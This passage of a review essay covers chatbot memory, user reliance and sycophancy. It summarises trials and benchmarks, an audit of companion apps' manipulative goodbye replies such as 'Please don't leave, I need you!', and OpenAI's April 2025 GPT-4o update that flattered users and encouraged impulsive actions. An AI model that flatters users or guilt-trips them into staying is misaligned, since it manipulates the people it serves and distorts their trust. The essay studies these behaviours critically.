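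That estimate is uncertain, and it depends on how the researchers sorted people into types. The trial also used Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model than the ones people use now, and a better model might have used its memories more effectively. But the trial had twice as many people as Google DeepMind's and ran for four times as many sessions, and it also found little evidence that memory by itself creates attachment.

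### Time spent, voice and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, but did not vary memory.

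People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had started. This doesn't establish that longer use caused the differences, because participants chose how long to use it. The researchers asked everyone for at least five minutes a day, and daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without one.

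The conditions that the researchers did assign had smaller and less intuitive effects. Although voice is more humanlike than text, people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, even when the voice was expressive. This advantage disappeared among heavy users.

### Whether people check the answers

These long trials mostly measure reliance by self-report. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, observed it more directly in a single sitting. They gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot automatically showed its answer to each question, and the researchers deliberately made three of the six answers wrong. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Half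 the participants had a warm chatbot and half a neutral one.

Participants were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong if its tone was warm. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on factors that predated the experiment, particularly how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked every answer, including correct ones, and others checked none. The researchers call the influence of warmth subconscious, but they can't establish that from their data because they recorded what people did, not why.

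This suggests that chatbots that seem continuous could gradually lead people to over-rely on them. If people decide whether to check an answer largely based on the trust they already have, whatever builds that trust over months will affect what they check later. A company could therefore increase reliance without making any single answer more persuasive. However, the study lasted only one sitting, so it couldn't show whether this happens over time.

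### Stored memories can make a chatbot more agreeable

Several studies have found that models are often more sycophantic when they have information about a user. A chatbot's answers can therefore get worse in this respect as it learns more about its user. Growing trust would do less harm if the answers got better too.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models. Each dilemma was adapted from a Reddit post by someone whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user might have done something wrong.

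Without information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such an answer 30% of the time. With a memory profile summarizing two weeks of a student's conversations, the rate rose by 45 percentage points. It also rose by 33 points from 36% for Claude Sonnet 4, and by 16 points from 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

The cause of the increase is uncertain. When the researchers gave Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini the full conversations instead of the profile, sycophancy rose by only 2 to 12 points, although the conversations contained far more about the student. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and the researchers think this instruction may have caused much of the increase. Some models also became more agreeable after long stretches of text unrelated to the student. A provider might therefore reduce the problem by changing how it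 tells the model to use a memory, without storing less.

The study also looked at a different form of sycophancy, in which a model's explanation of a policy moves closer to a student's political views. Adding the student's conversations had this effect only when the model could infer those views accurately.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a more mechanical cause. They generated conversations in which a simulated user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and passed them to three commercial memory systems. They then asked a model a question on which the belief would lead it astray. Their measure can be written as

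P(*y* = *y*\* | *y*₀ = *ŷ*)

where *y*₀ is the model's answer with no context, *ŷ* is the right answer, *y* is the answer with memory and *y*\* is the wrong answer that the user's belief favours. It is the share of questions the model had answered correctly on its own that it now got wrong in the user's favour.

On moral questions, this share was 5.7% when GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% with the three memory systems. On science and medical questions it rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge to counter the user's view.

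The difference between reading the conversation and reading the notes seems to come from what the notes leave out. Suppose the woman had told her assistant on Monday that she need not claim benefit until her redundancy pay ran out, and the assistant had corrected her. The memory system might save only "User plans to claim benefit when her redundancy pay runs out". On Thursday the model would receive her mistake as a fact about her, without the correction. Mem0, the system with the worst result for GPT-5.2, worked this way. Whether the assistant had challenged or supported the user's belief made little difference to later answers. But when the user had explicitly admitted the mistake, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or summarising the whole exchange, also reduced it.

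*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 pairs of stored memories and questions, which the researchers found with a search procedure designed to trigger sycophancy. A model failed if even one of its three answers was sycophantic. The median failure rate was about 97%, and GPT-5.2 did best at 59%. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories. Because the pairs were selected to cause failures and the scoring was strict, these rates are more useful for comparing models under pressure and do not estimate how often chatbots flatter their users.

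None of these experiments measured whether sycophancy caused by memory makes people trust a chatbot more, though there are reasons to expect it to. Sun and Wang, whose work Jain and colleagues summarise, found that agreeable behaviour increased users' trust when a chatbot was not especially friendly. Kirk and colleagues found that making their model warmer also raised its score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. A user who likes a warm assistant may therefore also get an agreeable one.

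If so, the woman could come to trust the assistant more for reasons that make it less deserving of trust. Her trust would become less well calibrated, in Lee and See's terms. She would have trouble noticing this, because an assistant that agrees with her about her dismissal will seem to understand the situation, especially if it remembers the details.

### What users gain from memory

Memory also has benefits, as companies advertise. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, correct stored beliefs changed a model's wrong answer to the right one in 72% to 87% of cases on moral questions and around 40% on scientific ones. In the Google DeepMind trial, the memory group submitted on average about half a suggestion more than the control group from the ten *plausible* uses for a paperclip (*d* = 0.17). This exploratory result was not corrected for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance.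 If it is not, memory made people slightly more willing to accept good suggestions but not noticeably more willing to accept bad ones.

Field studies give a better picture of what people value. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional-support companion with memory. Participants completed 1,093 sessions over 14 days. They rated the companion's guidance as more helpful as time went on, while their own messages became shorter. This may be because they no longer had to explain their circumstances each time, although they may also have been getting tired of typing. They appreciated it when the companion drew on earlier experiences, but were frustrated when it forgot a correction or repeated advice. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of memory from that of practice.

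*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots over four weeks with 60 adults from a university community. Both chatbots remembered past conversations, but one also received data from a ring that tracked the wearer's sleep, heart rate and activity, so it could connect a bad day with a short night's sleep. Among people who used this chatbot, 44% praised its personalisation, compared with 14% of the others. Their stress scores fell by 14%, compared with 4% in the other group, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

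The study also did not assign participants to groups at random. They answered one of two flyers, and only one offered a chance to try a smart ring, so people who liked tracking their health probably ended up with the chatbot that used it. Both chatbots had conversational memory, so the study tested only whether richer memory helps. People seem to find a chatbot with richer memory more personal, but this does not show that it makes them less stressed or that they should trust it more.

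Pulipaka and colleagues show why it is difficult for a provider to keep these benefits without the sycophancy. They gave models only the memories with a high enough cosine score against the user's question. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 reduced the average rate of sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it increased the rate at which models failed to use a memory they needed from 20% to 97%. At a threshold of 0.6, the woman's assistant would seldom flatter her, but it would usually fail to take into account that she was vegetarian.

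More specific instructions worked better than a crude filter. The researchers used an automated method to write guidance that told models to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. This guidance gave one of the best balances between the two kinds of failure. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a later test of the same problem, measures whether a model can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the case requires.

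### Comparing the studies

| Study | Design | Duration | What the researchers varied | Main result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Randomised trial, 992 people | 5 days | Memory, survey information or neither | No detectable effect of memory on closeness, over-reliance or regret | Short; small effects could escape it; instructions differed between groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised trial, 2,028 people | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Relationship-seeking raised attachment; memory did little | Older model; mostly self-reports |
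| Fang and colleagues | Randomised trial, 981 people | 4 weeks | Voice or text, topic | Heavier use went with more dependence | Amount of use not random; no group without a chatbot |
| Yazan and colleagues | Randomised experiment, 199 people | One sitting | Warm or neutral manner, right or wrong answers | Warmth raised agreement with wrong answers | Six trivia questions; no continuity |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Field study, 60 people | 4 weeks | Wearable data added to memory | More praise for personalisation; no significant difference in stress | Groups not random; both chatbots had memory |
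| Quan and colleagues | Field study, 19 people | 14 days | Nothing | Helpfulness ratings rose | No comparison group |
| Jain and colleagues | Test of 5 models on 38 students' real chats | 2 weeks of chats | Type of stored context | Memory profiles made 3 models more sycophantic | Not a commercial memory system; ten dilemmas |
| Bensal and colleagues | Test of 5 models on simulated chats | None | Full history or one of 3 memory systems | Memory systems raised sycophancy, mostly on moral questions | Simulated users |
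| Pulipaka and colleagues | Test of 18 models | None | Stored memories, instructions, filters | Median sycophancy failure of about 97% | Cases chosen to cause failure |

The sharpest conflict is between the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, which found that personalisation was associated with trust, and the two trials that assigned participants chatbots with or without memory, which found little effect. The survey and the trials may have measured different things. Kirk and colleagues found that people believe a warm chatbot knows them even when it has no memory, so survey respondents who call their chatbot personalised may partly be describing its warm manner.

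The trials also found different trends over time. Closeness rose throughout the five days of the Google DeepMind study, whereas people in the four-week study felt less understood each week. Both findings can be true, because Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly reading on the fifth day, when Akbulut and colleagues stopped. The early rise could be a temporary effect that the longer trial began measuring too late to detect.

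Personal conversation increased reliance in the study by Kirk and colleagues, but in Fang and colleagues' trial it was associated with slightly less emotional dependence. The studies made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. Kirk and colleagues compared personal topics with political debate and looked at whether people acted on the chatbot's advice, while Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of topic and looked at distress at being without the chatbot.

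Studies also disagree about whether trust is linked to checking. Pyae's survey found almost no link, while Yazan and colleagues recorded what people looked up and found that prior trust was among the main influences on checking. Recorded behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, but Yazan and colleagues used only six trivia questions, which is a narrow sample.

GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave it a memory profile, but its successor, GPT-5.2, gave way on up to 41% of moral questions in tests by Bensal and colleagues. The two studies used different memory systems and different questions. A provider would have to test its own model with its own memory system to find out whether its chatbot flatters users it remembers, and repeat the test whenever it changes either the model or the memory system.

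## Why companies encourage reliance and how they do it

A chatbot company earns almost nothing from a single conversation, so its income depends on people coming back. An assistant that remembers users and asks how they are gives them a reason to return. These features can also help users, so a company that profits from reliance is not necessarily exploiting them.

### From return visits to revenue

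*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six companion apps that made their money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Three (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) showed advertisements, and all but one sold premium features.

Small changes in the monthly cancellation rate can matter a great deal to a subscription business. If 5% of an app's subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and, at $20 a month, pays $400. If cancellations fall to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $500. The company earns 25% more per subscriber on average, whether people stay because the answers improved or because leaving became unpleasant.

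A company that sells subscriptions gains more from renewals than from long sessions. It pays for the computing power behind every reply, and someone who chats for three hours a day may pay the same as someone who only asks for recipes. Advertising gives a company more reason to prolong sessions, because longer ones have room for more advertisements. Gulati and Oliver cite OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT as a sign that conflicts between a chatbot's objectives and its users' interests are becoming more pressing.

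Continuity also makes it harder for a user to leave. After six months, the woman's assistant has stored that she is vegetarian, that she lost her job in March and that she likes short answers. She would have to provide all this again to a rival assistant. If she values the time and irritation at $30, her provider can keep her even when a rival's product is worth $20 more to her. Exporting her notes would reduce that effort, but she would still lose the tone she is used to.

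OpenAI recognised early that memory could both attract users and make them dependent. In a 2024 report quoted by AllSides (2024), the company wrote that storing details about a user and using them in conversation "creates both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

### Questions and greetings

A companion chatbot can start a conversation, for example by asking how a meeting went. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and gave it conversational goals that its 22 users did not know about. Over a month, they talked to it for about 75 hours. When Day kept asking how something had made them feel, they were more likely to see intentions behind its questions, and some felt "pushed". The study relied on interviews with a small group, so it can't show how much such questions increase use.

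A chatbot can also greet a returning user by saying it missed her. This gives her a false reason to return sooner next time, because it suggests that someone was waiting and that she neglected them by staying away.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye before closing an app, the chatbot gets one more chance to respond. De Freitas and colleagues first checked how often users do this. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell such as "gtg" (got to go). The share passed half in some of the longest conversations, but the researchers searched every message, so longer conversations also had more chances to contain a match.

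The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of the six apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

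Each app is weighted equally in the 37.4% figure, however many people use it. The figure is based on replies to a simulated user in a new conversation. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive reply may come from a role that another user wrote, though the company chooses which characters to display.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers built a companion called Jessie and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one goodbye message and a fictional app's reply, then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

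| Tactic | Reply in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after the reply | Average messages sent after it | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
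| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that people sent up to 14 times more messages after a manipulative reply to their goodbye than after a neutral one. The ratio is so large because almost everyone who received a neutral goodbye left immediately. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked mainly through curiosity, while anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among 250 participants who wrote back, 75% said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it; one reassured a pleading chatbot,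 "You have been more than enough."

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need continuity. A plea such as "I need you" might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for three years, but these experiments were too short to test that.

The clumsier tactics could drive customers away. The restraint reply raised people's intention to warn others about the app from 35 to 67 out of 100, and their agreement that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 37. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not significantly worsen any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. These are stated intentions about an app that the participants had not used. If real customers respond similarly, market pressure will discourage clingy replies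 but not the fear-of-missing-out reply, which is the most effective.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether companies had designed these replies or the replies had emerged from training. OpenAI's experience with an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, makes training a plausible explanation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models to behave as it wants. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings can reveal mistakes, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

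An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a model. Suppose the woman writes that her dismissal was outrageous and she plans to tell her former boss so. A frank reply, which suggests waiting until she has her redundancy pay, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings. A flattering reply, which urges her on, scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

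- Frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*
- Flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

When *w* is 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. When *w* is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The order switches at *w* = 0.375, so raising *w* past that point can lead the assistant to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should.

OpenAI believes that something similar happened. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version,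 which took about 24 hours.

Before release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare its results with the old version's. The company looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in these tests, and the results were good. Some of its expert testers, however, warned that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' response over the testers' concerns. People at the company chose the new signal and decided to release the model, though they need not have intended to make it flatter users. Usage figures could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, since people may come back more often to an assistant because it is useful or because it always agrees with them.

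In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where users tire of flattery, but it would help less with someone who has become dependent on the assistant and is satisfied with it. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

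*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, describes model behaviour as a mixture of deliberate design and its intended and unintended effects. A companion app's model trained to prolong sessions could end up pleading with people to stay, even if no employee had written such a line.

### When encouragement becomes manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator considers ideal for them. Making a person feel guilty when you know they have done nothing wrong is a typical case. Noggle's account explains the objection to a chatbot that begs not to be abandoned, because presumably nobody at the company thinks users wrong the software by ending a conversation. But it requires an intention to lead someone astray, which may be absent when the behaviour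 emerges from training.

Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. On this account, a company that optimises for approval or time spent can manipulate people without wanting to mislead them. The account may be too broad, because a catchy advertising jingle could count as manipulation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which is part of Anthropic's guidance for its models, defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", but this leaves open which means are illegitimate.

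Combining Noggle's and Klenk's accounts gives a narrower test for chatbots. Encouragement to stay or return is manipulative if it relies on a belief or feeling that the facts do not support, and if the provider uses it, or keeps it after learning its effect, because it keeps people using the chatbot. Another useful check is whether the message would still work if the user knew how and why the company had produced it. By this test, OpenAI was careless with the April update but did not manipulate its users, because it withdrew the update within days. A company that kept such a model to protect its usage figures would be manipulating its users.

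Suppose the woman's assistant opens with "How have you been since you lost your job?" She did lose her job, and the question is relevant to her life. She would probably not mind learning that software had retrieved a note about it. The same question could become manipulative if the provider found that upset users stayed longer and had the assistant ask it whenever she was about to leave. She would take the question as concern, but the provider would be using it to keep her online.

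The line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to judge, because she has to stay to find out whether staying is worthwhile. If the assistant then reminds her that her benefit claim is due on Friday, her curiosity was justified. If the assistant has nothing in particular to say and the provider uses the line on everyone, the line fails the test. In the experiment with Jessie, the researchers sent this line regardless of what the conversation had been about.

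The third line is "I missed you. It was lonely here without you." Nobody was lonely, so the line is manipulative if the provider uses it to bring her back. The best defence is that many users of companion apps choose a fictional character and know that its feelings are part of the story. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides understand don't express the speaker's own views. In a romance she asked for, the line doesn't necessarily deceive her. But people can feel an obligation to software even when they know what it is, as the polite replies to Jessie suggest. If she were trying to use the app less, the provider would still be exploiting guilt that she has no reason to feel.

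### What companies say they want

Companies can fairly reply that people also return to things because they are useful. The woman may have opened the assistant on Thursday because its advice on her redundancy letter had been good. Better answers will probably bring more return visits, so high retention alone is not evidence of manipulation. Someone who relies on an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may have made a sensible choice, and a provider would not help her by discouraging it.

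Some companies have also published aims that conflict with maximising use. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution to train its general-access Claude models. In it, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should avoid flattery and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds "real positive value" to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

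The constitution also sets limits for companies that build products on Claude. These companies may give Claude another name and personality, but they may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. A companion app could therefore call Claude "Jessie" but should not be able to make it plead with users to stay. Anthropic has a financial interest here too, as the constitution calls Claude central to the company's commercial success.

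OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec includes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". An earlier update, described in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, made explicit that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

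OpenAI's commitment depends largely on what counts as "non-beneficial", which the company has to judge. An hour with a companion chatbot may help one person through a bad night but keep another from calling a friend. Anthropic's standard of reflective endorsement gives more authority to the user, but Claude usually has to guess what the user would endorse. OpenAI also points out that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. A company could therefore follow its standard for replies and still design other parts of the service, such as memory, to make people return.

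### Whether the products follow these standards

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI's reasons include that training can lag behind changes to the Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible. In these tests, newer models followed the Spec more often, although OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules.

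OpenAI has also made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing, defining it, according to Search Engine Journal, as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The company's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians found that an October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. That range covers mental health emergencies and self-harm as well as reliance, and because the reductions are relative, they don't show how many poor replies remained.

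Outside tests, however, found that stored memories made both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 more sycophantic. The Model Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution does too, but it was published after Claude Sonnet 4 was released. Neither test measured whether a chatbot tries to keep people talking. The farewell audit did, but De Freitas and colleagues ran it only on companion apps. Repeating it on ChatGPT and Claude would be an inexpensive way to check part of what their makers promise.

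## Who controls what the chatbot remembers and when it changes

On most services, users have some control over stored memories, less over the persona and very little over the model version. For example, a user who told a chatbot that she lost her job can usually delete the note about it, but she can't stop the provider from replacing the model. After a replacement, the assistant could behave differently from the one she is used to, even if she has kept all her notes.

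### What users can see, correct, delete and keep

| Part of the chatbot | What a user can usually do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Read, correct or delete them, or switch memory off | Decide what the system saves unasked and when it uses it |
| Past conversations | Read, delete and export them | Decide how long copies stay in logs and backups |
| Persona | Choose a name, tone or style from the options on offer | Write the system instructions, and add or remove options |
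| Model version | Sometimes choose from a menu | Alter, reroute or retire models |
| The whole service | Leave | Sell it or close it |

Users can often see only part of what a chatbot remembers about them, as with ChatGPT's memory summary and Replika's memory tab. A user can correct a note such as "seems worried about money" only if the provider shows it to her.

Deleting a memory can take several steps. The redundancy may appear in Monday's conversation, the saved note, a running summary and every later conversation that mentioned it. OpenAI has advised ChatGPT users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. Copies may also stay in the provider's logs for a time, and a court can order the provider to keep them longer. For several months in 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI required the company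 to keep chats that users had deleted. If a provider has already trained a model on a conversation, deleting the conversation doesn't remove its influence from the model's weights.

Users can move some of this material to a rival. Anthropic, for example, offers a prepared request that people can paste into their old chatbot, asking it to write out what it has stored about them. They then paste the answer into Claude, though the old chatbot may have left things out. The European Union's data protection law also gives people a right to take the personal data they provided to a company, in a form that software can read. Regulators have interpreted this right to exclude what the company inferred, so the woman could take her messages but might have no right to take the guess about her worries.

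Ordinary users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Replika cannot choose a fixed version of the model or keep their own copy to stop the chatbot from changing. Software developers who pay to use a model directly can often choose a dated version, called a snapshot, which stays the same until the company withdraws it. Someone who downloads a model with openly available weights can keep using it indefinitely if they have a powerful enough computer.

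### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people who started using ChatGPT in that period had therefore never known another default. OpenAI updated the model several times without changing its name. One update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI reversed it in April 2025.

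On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. At the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying users, and it later acknowledged that some of them needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

The restored option had a limit that the menu did not show. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A person who selected GPT-4o could therefore be moved to another model when they started to talk about a bereavement.

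OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT is also so large that 0.1% of its users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also withdrew the developer version of GPT-4o that had followed ChatGPT's updates. As of August 2026, developers could still use a snapshot from November 2024, but Wu notes that OpenAI had not released a snapshot of the later GPT-4o. Someone with the technical skill to use the 2024 snapshot could keep talking to GPT-4o, but only to an earlier version than the one ChatGPT had last offered.

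### Why people wanted it back

Two studies examined posts from the #Keep4o movement. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user called the loss of their creative partner "a huge blow to business". Around 6% of posts expressed both.

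Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai tested the connection by searching for phrases about losing choice and checking whether the same posts also used the language of rights and consent. Lai treats the result as an association. It is weak evidence that one led to the other, because someone who complains that a company took away their choice is already close to talking about rights.

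Wu's study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons.

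Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. This fits with OpenAI having replaced the model without deleting users' memories. People mostly said they missed how GPT-4o treated them, which their notes could not preserve. However, the categories overlap, and 63% of the posts about personalised support or shared history also mentioned trust or the relationship.

In 46% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they called for access to the old model, GPT-4o. Users asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, in about 12% of the posts, and for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%.

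Neither study can show how most GPT-4o users felt, because people who liked GPT-5 or did not notice the change had little reason to post under #Keep4o. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each, so very active campaigners probably influenced the percentages. The checks on the automated sorting are also unfinished. So far, one person has recoded 200 posts, only for the reasons they gave, and agreement with the majority of five models ranged from moderate to substantial across the main categories. The studies are good evidence of what committed protesters wanted and of how strongly some people can object when a company replaces a model.

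### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, for a total of 2,100 replies. An automated system scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

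| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly. If the models had been equally empathetic, differences at least this large would have arisen by chance about one time in nine. The two safety measures did differ. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional.

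In one script, which resembles the woman's situation, a user anxious about losing a job mentions sleeping pills and resignation in the eighth message. At that point, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 6.4, while GPT-5-mini's fell to 8.6. The gap was wider in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never dropped below 7.8. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

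Keeman and Keeman's study is too limited to support their conclusion that users misidentified what had changed. It tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, while many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5. The researchers also used the versions sold to developers, with their own short instructions, so the GPT-4o they tested may not have been the one that ChatGPT users missed. The empathy scores were all near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to detect differences. No human expert checked the scores, which came from a system owned by a company that one of the researchers founded. Warmth, humour and a familiar style may also matter to users without counting as empathy on a clinical scale.

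The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered its occasional moments of unusual understanding. Their own results make this doubtful, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and no comparable movement formed around it. They reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, although OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT. The crisis results are more useful because they suggest that a model people loved could be worse at noticing when they were in danger.

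### Replika and Soulmate

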